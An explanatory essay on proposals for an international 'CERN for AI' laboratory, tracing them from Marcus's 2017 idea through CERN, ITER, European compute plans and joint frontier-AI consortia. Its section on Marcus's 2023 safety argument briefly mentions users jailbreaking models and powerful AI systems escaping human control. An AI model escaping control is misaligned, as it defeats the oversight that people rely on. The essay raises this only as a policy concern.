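# "CERN for AI": proposals for a shared international AI laboratory as science diplomacy

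## What is a "CERN for AI"?

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed international body, funded largely by governments, that would research artificial intelligence. The name comes from CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, which runs a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested the idea in 2017. Since then, researchers, think tanks and politicians have used the name for quite different institutions, including a public rival to the technology companies, a safety institute, a European computing centre and a worldwide project to build the most capable AI systems.

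CERN is a treaty organisation with more than twenty member states, which pay into a common budget to build particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. According to Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, it was founded in 1954 to pool expertise and resources for fundamental research. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson using its best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider. CERN's physicists publish their findings. Proposals for AI differ a good deal in which of these features they copy.

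### Science for diplomacy

European governments founded CERN after the Second World War partly to bring scientists from divided countries back into contact, and some advocates hope that an AI laboratory could do the same for today's rivals. The usual term for this aim, "science for diplomacy", comes from *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010), a report that Britain's Royal Society prepared with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The report defines it as the use of scientific cooperation to improve relations between countries.

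They distinguish science for diplomacy from two other activities. "Science in diplomacy" means giving foreign policy makers scientific advice, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. "Diplomacy for science" means helping scientists to cooperate across borders, for instance by negotiating contracts, intellectual property terms and visas. It differs from science for diplomacy in who benefits. Arranging a shared telescope because astronomers need one is diplomacy for science, whereas setting up a shared laboratory to improve relations between countries is science for diplomacy.

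The Royal Society and AAAS used CERN as an example of both diplomacy for science and science for diplomacy. They listed the Large Hadron Collider under diplomacy for science, together with ITER, the international fusion reactor project in France, because each costs more than one country can pay. They also called CERN perhaps the best example of an institution that reflects the goals of science for diplomacy, because it enabled some of the first post-war contacts between German and Israeli scientists and kept links open to the Eastern bloc. A planner could therefore copy CERN's shared machine without also trying to improve relations between countries.

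In the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), the two bodies reduced the three senses to two. "Science impacting diplomacy" covers scientific advice and science for diplomacy. "Diplomacy impacting science" covers government support for joint facilities, as well as the sanctions and funding restrictions that governments use to limit cooperation. They made the change because people confused the similar phrases and many activities fitted more than one of them. They also accepted that the 2010 version had been too optimistic and had neglected cases in which science causes rivalry. Their example was the competition between the United States and China over technologies such as AI and semiconductors, which the two governments left out when they renewed their science and technology agreement. A CERN for AI that included both countries would require them to cooperate on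 a subject that this agreement leaves out.

The 2025 framework has not cleared up the confusion over CERN, which it lists as an example of diplomacy impacting science. The Royal Society and AAAS also use that heading for bringing scientists together to strengthen international relations, although they say science for diplomacy belongs under the other heading. Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025) object in *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?* that the framework oversimplifies the messy realities of power and politics. The 2010 term "science for diplomacy" is still more useful for judging a proposed laboratory, because it identifies one purpose that a proposal either has or lacks. The 2025 framework adds the necessary caution that states use science diplomacy to pursue their own interests, which may be competitive.

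### Marcus's argument in 2017

In June 2017 Marcus, a New York University professor who had recently sold an AI start-up to Uber, spoke at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations meeting in Geneva. According to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017), he said that the field had made real progress on perception but not much on the rest of intelligence, and that even perception was unreliable, since an app on his phone had mistaken a water bottle for a pen. He argued that companies were busy commercialising recent breakthroughs, while research laboratories worked too separately from one another. He doubted that any existing way of organising research could efficiently produce the next generation of AI, and pointed to nearby CERN as a model for one that might.

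Marcus explained his argument further that July in a New York Times article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. Deep learning, which trains layered neural networks on large amounts of data, picks up statistical patterns from the bottom up. Marcus thought it useless for "top-down" knowledge, meaning a working model of how the world behaves. As an example, he challenged any robot to match his three-year-old daughter, who had climbed out of a chair backwards, through the gap between the seat and the back, without having seen anyone do it and without trial and error.

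Marcus thought that combining the two kinds of knowledge would take large projects, and he chose machine reading as his example. To understand text, a machine would have to parse sentences, connect their content with other knowledge and infer what the writer had left unstated. He thought each of these tasks would occupy a single university laboratory for a lifetime. Google and Facebook had the resources, but the need to report quarterly results pushed them towards narrow problems such as placing advertisements and screening videos. CERN had thousands of scientists, billions of dollars and tightly defined goals, and it shared its results with the world. OpenAI, which he cited as one of the largest "open" efforts in AI, then had about 50 staff. He therefore called for an international mission to teach machines to read, with the resulting AI as a public good.

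*Panellists At UN* (Kenny, 2017) reported that funding came up at once in Geneva, where Robert Opp of the World Food Programme asked who would pay and whether a government agency would have to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said such an institution would not need immense spending on equipment, and Marcus agreed. This is surprising in hindsight, because equipment is the main reason states share the cost of CERN. Marcus wanted to copy how CERN organises people around a common problem. The shared machine entered the proposals later, once AI research came to depend on very large amounts of compute (chips and the data centres that house them).

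Marcus's technical example is now out of date. He wrote in 2017 that nobody had designed a machine that could read reliably at the level of a sixth grader. Language models now read, summarise and reason about difficult texts far above that level. Companies built them without an international mission, mainly by scaling up the deep learning that he thought insufficient.

Some parts of the institutional argument have held up better than others, and the claim that universities are too small has become stronger. Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, judges that even if groups of elite universities shared computer centres costing 10 to 100 million dollars, the resources would be at least 100 times too small. He looks instead to projects on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider.

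The claim that companies would neglect machine reading has held up less well. They neglected it only until it looked profitable, so anyone who repeats the argument today needs to identify a problem that would stay unprofitable even if solved, or one whose solution companies would keep to themselves. The remaining argument is that AI should be a public good. It never depended on a technical forecast, and the companies' success has made it more pressing. But it concerns ownership and access, and it does not by itself require a laboratory, because governments could also regulate companies or buy access for researchers.

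### The turn to safety in 2023

By 2023 Marcus had turned to the risks of AI, a problem that fitted his argument better. In April that year he and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in The Economist. They warned that the new generation of AI tools might increase cybercrime, flood elections with misinformation and help people to design toxins, and they called for an International Agency for AI. In a passage that Marcus later quoted in Communications of the ACM, they proposed that the agency be "global, neutral, non-profit", take guidance from governments, large technology companies, non-profits and academia, and look for both "governance and technical solutions".

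Marcus and Reuel's agency would both make rules and do research, jobs that later authors tend to give to separate bodies, so it was not quite a CERN. *The world's very big AI test* (Wright, 2023) gave as precedents the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites, and, as a softer option, the International Civil Aviation Organization. Neither is chiefly a research laboratory. Marcus recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him before a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he favoured an international agency, and then, to Marcus's amazement, endorsed it in front of the senators.

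Marcus came back to the laboratory in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI summit, with an essay in favour of a CERN for AI safety. AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, testing them for dangerous abilities and preventing misuse. Marcus held that his reasons from 2017 still applied: some problems might be too complex for individual laboratories and of too little financial interest to large companies. (He recalled having had medicine in mind in 2017. The article of that year is mostly about machine reading, and medicine appears in it as a later application.)

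Marcus cited the companies' meagre results as evidence. Nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts, or that users could not "jailbreak" it (trick it into ignoring its rules). Models also could not reliably predict what harm their advice might cause. He thought the best idea on offer was "Constitutional AI", the company Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, but he still considered it inadequate. He also thought the British summit focused too much on machines that might one day escape human control, and he wanted research to give equal attention to what criminals and terrorists could do with the models already available.

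However, meagre results are weak evidence of neglect, because the problems may simply be hard, in which case a public laboratory would struggle with them too. Some of the failures on Marcus's list also cost the companies money, because customers want accurate models, and for these, the example of machine reading weakens his argument. His argument is stronger for dangers that mostly harm outsiders, such as a model helping a terrorist or the loss of control over a powerful system, because a company that prevents them pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. The essay contains no plan for who would join the laboratory, what it would cost or where it would be located.

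The Geneva security policy centre GCSP billed Marcus as a speaker at a debate on what a CERN for AI should be. By then, the European Union's InvestAI programme and a Swiss-led computing network called ICAIN were already drawing on the comparison with CERN. The organisers described the proposals as ambiguous. They asked whether the body should train frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), develop socially useful applications, or pursue fundamental and safety research. They also asked whether it should be a central facility, a distributed network or simply a way of funding research.

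### Four institutions under one name

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". They describe four kinds of institution, which differ as much in their diplomatic aims as in their technical ones: a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international safety institute, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models.

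The public counterweight is the version closest to what Marcus had in mind in 2017. CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories, has used the name since 2018 for the publicly owned AI infrastructure described in its *CERN for AI*. Baldi's plea for academic computing is a proposal of the same kind. These proposals are meant to counter large companies, and foreign governments take part as partners who share the cost, which makes this diplomacy for science in the 2010 terminology. Scientists from hostile countries might well meet in such a laboratory, but nobody proposes it for that reason.

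Diplomacy is a more prominent aim when the proposed laboratory is a safety institute. Chatham House suggests that a CERN-like body might let states tackle the problems of AI governance "in an environment of depoliticized cooperation". Rival governments have some common interest in safety, since none of them gains from AI that fails unpredictably or arms criminals. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has voiced a similar hope. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces an exchange at Davos in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to one. He answered "I think so" and added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as artificial general intelligence came near. Still, a safety institute is science for diplomacy only if rivals belong to it. Allied countries could do much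 of the same research among themselves, but this would not change their relations with China.

The European version deliberately excludes rivals. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a laboratory for trustworthy AI with 35 billion euros over three years to secure competitive compute, whereas Marcus and Russell had imagined modest equipment. Its proposal, *Building CERN for AI*, would at first open membership only to states in the EU and the European Economic Area and to trusted partners. The plan answers a call by the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, and aims to strengthen Europe's technology. It might improve relations among the members, but it is a competitive measure towards the United States and China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a wider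 group of "bridge powers", mid-sized states that would build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty.

A joint frontier project would require the most from rivals. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a single civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites, in which many countries and companies pool their resources to develop AI securely and in the global interest. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a version in which one facility would centralise the training of frontier models while a separate international agency monitored everyone else. Only countries that made verifiable commitments to safe computing practices could import large numbers of chips.

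That last condition takes the proposal somewhat beyond science for diplomacy. In 2010 the Royal Society and AAAS associated the term with "soft power", the capacity to attract and persuade, and contrasted it with military or economic coercion. Withholding chips is economic coercion, which makes the proposal closer to an arms control agreement with the shared laboratory as the reward. Such a bargain could change relations between the United States and China more than any of the other designs, but both would have to accept it. If either stayed out, the project would become another competitor at the frontier, which is roughly what the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes for the bridge powers from the start.

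## Did CERN and ITER bring rivals together?

CERN united countries that had recently been at war, but they were already becoming partners when it opened, and the Soviet Union did not join. ITER is a closer precedent for a laboratory shared by today's rivals, because its members include the United States, Russia and China.

### The founding of CERN

At a UNESCO meeting in Florence in June 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution calling for regional research centres with shared instruments, above all in Western Europe. According to The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950), the first was to be a nuclear physics laboratory with a cyclotron, an early type of particle accelerator. In *CERN's early history revisited* (2005), Schopper, a former head of CERN, writes that the resolution essentially summed up two earlier initiatives, and he gives much of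 the credit to European physicists such as Edoardo Amaldi and Pierre Auger.

Twelve states approved CERN's founding convention in 1953: Belgium, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, West Germany and Yugoslavia. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Each member has one vote on the governing council, though contributions depend on national income and the largest economies pay the most. In the version amended in 1971, the budget needs a two-thirds majority, and admitting a new member requires the consent of all existing members. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Members may withhold information if they think sharing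 it would harm their security.

The founders could exclude military work because they had chosen their subject carefully. Around 1950, nuclear physics still included reactors and bombs as well as fundamental particles. The historian John Krige explains in Physics Today (2004) that Rabi firmly opposed giving the laboratory a reactor because he expected governments to put their national atomic programmes, and their private dealings with Washington, ahead of any joint project that included one. A reactor would also have kept out West Germany, where the Allies restricted nuclear research. An accelerator was costly and scientifically important, but had little direct use for industry or the armed forces.

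### American aims and the Soviet response

The United States never became a member of CERN, but Krige argues that it supported the laboratory for strategic reasons. Its main aim was to bring West Germany back into European science, inside an organisation that would confine West German physicists to non-military research. Rabi spoke a month after France had announced the Schuman Plan, which placed coal and steel production under supranational control for similar reasons. American officials also expected American technology to benefit from European basic research, particularly as work on the hydrogen bomb was drawing American physicists back to weapons. Open discussion at CERN would also let American scientists discreetly find out what their colleagues from the Soviet Union and elsewhere could do.

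When Schopper stressed the laboratory's European origins, Krige replied that he had meant only to show that Rabi had a foreign policy agenda, not to assign credit. The two accounts are compatible, since European physicists wanted an accelerator and the State Department wanted a stable and united Western Europe. But the American role weakens CERN as a precedent for cooperation between today's leading AI powers. Unlike France and West Germany, the United States and China have no common protector that wants them to cooperate.

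CERN had one communist member, Yugoslavia, whose leader Tito had broken with Stalin and was seeking closer ties with the West. The Soviet Union approached CERN informally in 1955 and was rejected, CERN having suspended the admission of new members for at least two years. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, by Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, describes how a Soviet deputy minister, Boris Vannikov, then told the Communist Party leadership that Washington had orchestrated CERN and would exploit its results. Vannikov, whose ministry was responsible for Soviet atomic weapons, doubted that paying for part of the laboratory would guarantee the communist countries access in a crisis, and he proposed an eastern institute instead.

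Eleven socialist states, including China, founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow, in March 1956. Within two years of CERN's opening, each side of the Cold War had its own international physics laboratory. Soviet leaders still intended to deal with Western laboratories, and thought a powerful accelerator of their own would let them do so from a secure position.

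### Exchanges across the Iron Curtain

CERN and Dubna began formal talks in 1959, and three Dubna physicists came to Geneva the following summer for six months. In July 1967, CERN signed an agreement with the Soviet atomic energy committee for a much larger collaboration on a new accelerator near Serpukhov, south of Moscow. The accelerator reached 76 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a measure of particle energy), compared with 28 GeV at CERN. CERN agreed to supply equipment for extracting the beam and separating its particles, and mixed teams would build, test and use that equipment.

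The teams finished their first joint experiments by the end of 1968, months after Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia. Physics Today's *CERN‐Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969) reported that Western and Soviet scientists had never before worked together on an instrument that both had helped equip.

Getting the equipment to Serpukhov took considerable diplomacy, because Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Hof and colleagues show that Swiss officials interpreted the rules generously and let CERN declare its own shipments. Other European governments gave permission, but the United States blocked a laser and some similar equipment, and the Serpukhov staff had to find replacements. Even research with no direct military purpose therefore depended on export licences, and such licences would matter far more for a laboratory built around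 advanced AI chips.

The physicists had competitive motives as well as diplomatic ones. One CERN engineer calculated that the Serpukhov machine would let Europeans work at energies close to those of a planned American accelerator before the Americans switched it on. American physicists saw this and pressed for their own exchanges. Gilberto Bernardini, who sat on CERN's science policy committee, thought the Serpukhov project was more political than scientific, and expected trouble persuading his government to pay for it if the physics was doubtful.

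### ITER: rivals as full members

ITER is meant to show that nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, could work as a source of power. Its political origin was the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed international work on fusion. According to ITER, the summit gave the decisive push to a collaboration that was already "long-running". The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community started joint design work in 1988. The United States left at the end of the 1990s after Congress stopped funding the project, and the remaining partners designed a smaller, cheaper machine. The United States returned in 2003.

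Seven members signed the current ITER agreement in 2006: the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe, as host, pays 45.6 percent of construction costs, and the others pay 9.1 percent each. According to ITER, about nine-tenths of these contributions come as finished components, systems or buildings, and the rest as money. All members share the experimental results and any intellectual property the project generates. Each member thus trains its own industry for the next stage, a prototype power plant. But a late or faulty part from one country can delay everyone else.

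ITER has cost far more and taken far longer than its founders expected. *ITER parties sign agreement*, a notice from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, estimated a cost of 5 billion euros over ten years, with operation from 2016. A revised plan in 2016 set 2025 as the date for first plasma, the first hot, electrically charged gas in the machine. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* reported that managers proposed a plan in 2024 under which research operation would begin in 2035. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* adds that the project's expected end has moved from 2042 to 2059.

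*Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution to ITER alone at 25.8 billion euros, 4.2 billion more than before. The new figure is about five times the original estimate for building the entire machine, although inflation explains part of the increase and the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

ITER has made good progress against its 2024 plan, although its managers had just moved the target back by ten years. In *ITER* (2026), a January talk in Tokyo, director-general Pietro Barabaschi reported a schedule index of 1.03 and a cost index of 1.15, meaning that the project had completed 3 percent more work than planned and that each euro spent had produced work budgeted at 1.15 euros. ITER (2026) reported in June that its council was satisfied with the work under the new plan. Engineers installed the seventh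 of the reactor's nine main modules on 25 and 26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and expect to install the last two by mid-2027.

### Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

CERN and ITER responded in opposite ways to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. CERN suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks. In December 2023 its council decided not to renew the cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024, as Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reported.

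CERN's agreement with Russia has ended, but CERN made an exception for Dubna, the laboratory that the Soviet Union founded as an alternative to CERN. Dubna is an intergovernmental organisation, so its legal status differs from that of Russian national institutes. It is less clear how much cooperation continued in practice, because Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) says that CERN had completely suspended work with Dubna in March 2022.

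ITER kept Russia as a full member, and the two have since grown closer. In June 2026 Barabaschi travelled to Saint Petersburg to sign an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre, on joint research and the training of young scientists, according to ITER (2026). The following month Russia's science minister visited the site in France and called ITER "a unique space of trust".

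The difference comes mostly from the two bodies' legal structures. Russia was never a member of CERN, so the council only had to suspend its observer status and let a five-year contract run out. CERN's convention also allows a two-thirds majority to remove a member state that fails to meet its obligations. ITER's agreement has no such clause. In 2022 a White House spokesperson gave this as the reason the United States had to keep working with Russia there, as Ambrose reported for the American Physical Society.

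Practical dependence on Russia also matters. A Russian scientist told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that Russia's components would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to replace. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the EU's auditors are also worried about Russia's role. According to Science|Business, they told the EU that it could cause further delays and higher costs.

The experience of FAIR, an accelerator laboratory under construction in Germany, suggests that dependence on a partner may matter more than the partner's formal membership. Russia joined FAIR by treaty in 2010, and independent lawyers found no legal grounds for excluding it after the invasion. FAIR nevertheless cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers, and much of the practical cooperation stopped although Russia kept its legal position. A treaty without an expulsion clause can therefore preserve a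 rival's membership without making the other members work with it.

People disagree about whether joint laboratories should keep operating through a crisis. In *The unpeaceful atom*, Lapenko (2026) argues from Ukraine that Russia's war has destroyed the idea of business "outside politics", but that people still hold the same illusion about large scientific projects. She regards ITER as a sanctions loophole that benefits Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The features that help a joint laboratory last through a crisis also make it hard for members to penalize an aggressor.

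### Did science build trust, or follow it?

The order of events suggests that leaders usually decided to improve relations first, then used physics as a respectable and fairly safe way to do it. Western European governments had created the Council of Europe in 1949 and were planning to pool coal and steel before they agreed on CERN. The first exchanges with Dubna began as tensions were easing, after a 1955 UN conference on peaceful atomic energy. France reached its own agreement on Serpukhov in 1966 as part of President de Gaulle's policy of closer relations with Moscow, and ITER came out of a summit.

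Later events do not show that the projects had much influence on relations between rivals. The United States left ITER over money when its relations with Russia were comparatively good. Decades of joint work at CERN and ITER did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, though no laboratory could reasonably be expected to prevent a war.

There is better evidence that joint science can keep contacts going once they exist. The Serpukhov project continued after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. CERN's exchanges with the Soviet Union also survived the imprisonment of the physicist Yuri Orlov, although some CERN staff questioned whether they should. At the formal inauguration of the Serpukhov collaboration in 1972, CERN's director-general said that joint laboratory work had helped the two sides to understand each other's methods. That is a real benefit, but it concerns trust between physicists. Trust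 between governments is harder to show, and the historians who have studied these exchanges do not claim to have measured it. (The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, is a stronger candidate because it dealt directly with arms control.)

Hof and colleagues offer a third explanation, that laboratories and governments sought partners because they were competing for scientific leadership. This fits the Cold War record better than either trust or thaw alone. Even after leaders had removed the barriers, exchange was like a "pumped, energy-demanding system" that officials and physicists had to keep running. Governments also used it to display their superiority and sometimes to spy. On this account, rivals can cooperate without trusting each other, as long as each expects to gain something.

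Historians also object to how politicians tell CERN's story. In 2016 Carlos Moedas, then the EU's research commissioner, traced modern European science diplomacy to CERN's founding. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay by a historian of European scientific cooperation, calls this a "foundational myth". European states had coordinated observations of the transits of Venus in the eighteenth century, and CERN had no formal cooperation with the EU or its predecessors during the Cold War. The essay accepts that CERN was a powerful symbol, and it also gives practical reasons for its success, such as the training and equipment it gave poorer members. A new laboratory could copy these practices more easily than the symbolism.

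### What AI has in common with physics and fusion

CERN and ITER had three advantages: the machine was too expensive for one country, commercial returns were far in the future, and the work had little direct military use. AI shares the first only in part. Mid-sized states have much the same reason to pool money for compute as CERN's founders had for accelerators. The United States and China lack that reason because each has companies that already build advanced AI models, so each would be sharing an advantage it could keep for itself.

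Commercial value is an even clearer difference, because companies already sell AI. ITER's members agreed to share intellectual property when commercial fusion plants were a much more distant prospect than they are now. In December 2026 the European Commission published a strategy for turning decades of publicly funded fusion research into an industrial advantage, with a framework for commercial plants in place by 2034. Governments would probably find it harder to agree to share intellectual property in fusion today, and harder still in AI.

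AI also has immediate military uses that are difficult to separate from its civilian ones. Rabi could leave out the reactor and still have a first-rate physics laboratory, but a single AI model can both write ordinary software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems. CERN's duty to publish would be risky for such a model, since anyone who copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has the model itself. Planners who want rivals as members would therefore need to choose, as Rabi did, a part of the field that each side is willing to share. Training frontier models seems too sensitive, as the reactor was. Research on testing models and making them reliable is more plausible, if it can be kept separate from the capabilities that states want to protect.

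## What would the present proposals build, and who would belong?

Most current proposals are for building general-purpose AI models. Rivals are less willing to share these than any other part of the field, so the proposals restrict who can join. The European plans are for Europe and its partners. Some plans for an international project would admit China, but only if it gave up training the largest models on its own.

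### Europe's competing versions

CAIRNE, the network of AI laboratories formerly called CLAIRE, has the strictest definition of a CERN for AI. Two of its board members, Hoos and Irgens, list six attributes that they think made CERN succeed. A treaty between governments created it. It takes only public money and is independent of companies, individual states and bodies such as the European Commission. Each member country sends both a scientist and a political delegate to the governing body. Its funding is large and secure for decades, its work is concentrated in one place, and visiting researchers take what they learn back to their home institutions. Hoos and Irgens want EU states and like-minded countries to found an AI centre on the same model.

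They argue for it on the grounds of technological sovereignty, which CERN's history supports less well. They write that CERN's founders needed to understand atomic technology for Europe to become independent. But the founders kept reactors out of CERN, and European countries developed their nuclear industries mostly through national programmes. The six attributes are a good guide to running a durable laboratory for basic science, but it is less clear that they would give Europe an AI industry.

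The Centre for Future Generations is more willing to depart from CERN. Its 2024 report proposed a budget of 30 to 35 billion euros over three years, a single hub for researchers and one to five separate computing sites. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki estimate that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each combining two AI chips. Companies that passed screening could help fund the laboratory and would receive dividends from any models it sold.

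The centre's later blueprint borrows its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme directors have wide freedom to back risky projects. Member countries would keep ultimate control. Two boards of outside experts would check whether the work served the laboratory's mission and whether a model was fit to scale up or release. Researchers would publish what they responsibly could and keep sensitive work behind several levels of security, a large departure from CERN's duty to publish.

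The Centre for Future Generations and CAIRNE disagree on the laboratory's legal form. The Centre prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership that EU law already provides for. That would probably be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but it would tie the laboratory to the EU institutions, and CAIRNE wants it to be independent of them.

The Commission has used the name for programmes that fall short of what either group wants. Ursula von der Leyen said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission has since compared both its AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, and its support for AI in science to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens accuse it of playing with words, because the gigafactories are a series of supercomputers and the science programme is largely research grants.

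Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reported in July that the Commission wanted the gigafactories running by mid-2028. A shared laboratory could use them, but they come with no common staff or research agenda. In October the Commission added RAISE, a scheme through which companies and foundations pledge models, computing time and data to scientists. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), the first contributors include Nvidia and Google DeepMind. The scheme may well help researchers, but it makes them more reliant on the companies that CAIRNE wanted a public laboratory to counterbalance.

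### The laboratory Europe has launched

France, Germany and the Commission also planned something closer to a laboratory, the Frontier AI Initiative. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes it as a well-funded non-profit, open to partners outside Europe and due to start in the first quarter of 2026. Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026) reports that in February the organisers had still not settled its funding, location or leadership.

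On 2 December 2026, the governments of Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which appears to be the same project under a new name. It starts with more than 1 billion euros, according to the French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed 800 million euros of initial funding over five years. EFAI is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

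EFAI meets some of CAIRNE's conditions, since several states are pooling resources for a dedicated laboratory that promises open science. It fails the condition on public funding, because most of the money announced so far is private.

EFAI is also much smaller than the laboratory the Centre for Future Generations proposed. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. The centre's proposal calls for 200,000 superchips containing 400,000 chips, so EFAI would have roughly 3 percent as many. Its starting budget is also about 3 percent of the one the centre proposed.

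Such a small laboratory cannot expect to outspend the leading companies on language models, and its founders say they want to go beyond such models. Bertuzzi found that an internal planning document included research on "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave. This is close to the "top-down" knowledge that Marcus said in 2017 he wanted an international project to pursue. If current methods keep improving as they have, however, EFAI will have chosen the wrong approach.

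Physicists have made a further European proposal. Giorgio Parisi, who won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2021, and Pierluigi Contucci, a professor at the University of Bologna, promoted a European CERN for AI at a meeting there on 9 October 2025. *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Parisi and Contucci, 2025) asks for a scientific and cultural institution, independent of corporate and political interests, and explicitly not an industrial facility. Parisi also took part in a debate on the plan at the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy, in February 2026, which the research minister closed, according to the programme for *Un centro europeo per l'intelligenza artificiale* (Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, 2026). In August 2026, *Una proposta innovativa* (Zazoom, 2026), an Italian news digest, reported that Parisi had called for a European CERN for AI, with no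 timetable or budget.

### European budgets and company spending

The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint proposes a budget of 10 to 12 billion euros a year. Microsoft planned to spend 80 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2025, according to the blueprint. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic, a younger and smaller company, disclosed about 895 billion dollars in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

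The European figure of 35 covers three years, while Anthropic's 895 is a total of commitments for future years, and payments may be spread unevenly over a much longer period. The ratio of about 25 to one therefore doesn't show how much more the company will spend than Europe over the same period. Anthropic also needs a great deal of computing power to serve its customers, which a research laboratory would not. Microsoft's figure is a fairer comparison because it covers one year, but it too includes data centres for customers.

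The European budget was set for an earlier stage of the competition. In 2024 the centre's aim was to be competitive with the leading companies by 2026. It has since estimated that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5 times a year, which would mean a twelvefold rise in two years. Even the full 35 billion euros might therefore buy only a brief place near the frontier. The centre replies that money is not decisive, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built strong models with comparatively few resources. That example is more encouraging for a laboratory with new ideas than for one that plans to succeed by buying chips.

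### Building frontier AI together

The proposals for a joint frontier project address this disadvantage by including the leaders or stopping them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes both. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computation.

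Hausenloy and colleagues suggested limiting training runs to 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would withhold AI chips from countries that refused to sign or broke the rules. The laboratory would be one of the most secure sites on Earth, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Staff would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Managers would vet research before sharing it, even with member states.

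MAGIC copies CERN's international membership but almost none of its openness. Its designers acknowledge that broad membership conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced work. They set aside whether governments would agree to it. Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause shows how hard it would be to start one, since each company's consent depends on everyone else's.

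Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, imagines a coalition of companies and states that could start small and grow. Not everyone would have to agree at once, but the coalition would be one more competitor until it included most of the leading developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's November 2025 blueprint for mid-sized states accepts from the start that its project would be one more competitor. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, has moved from supporting a CERN for AI to supporting a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Such a partnership would have the leading companies and most of the advanced chips, which a European laboratory lacks.

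William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has written the most detailed proposal for an allied project. *An international project to develop AGI*, which he published as unfinished work in January 2026, models the project on Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need the project's approval to train any other model using more than 10²⁷ operations.

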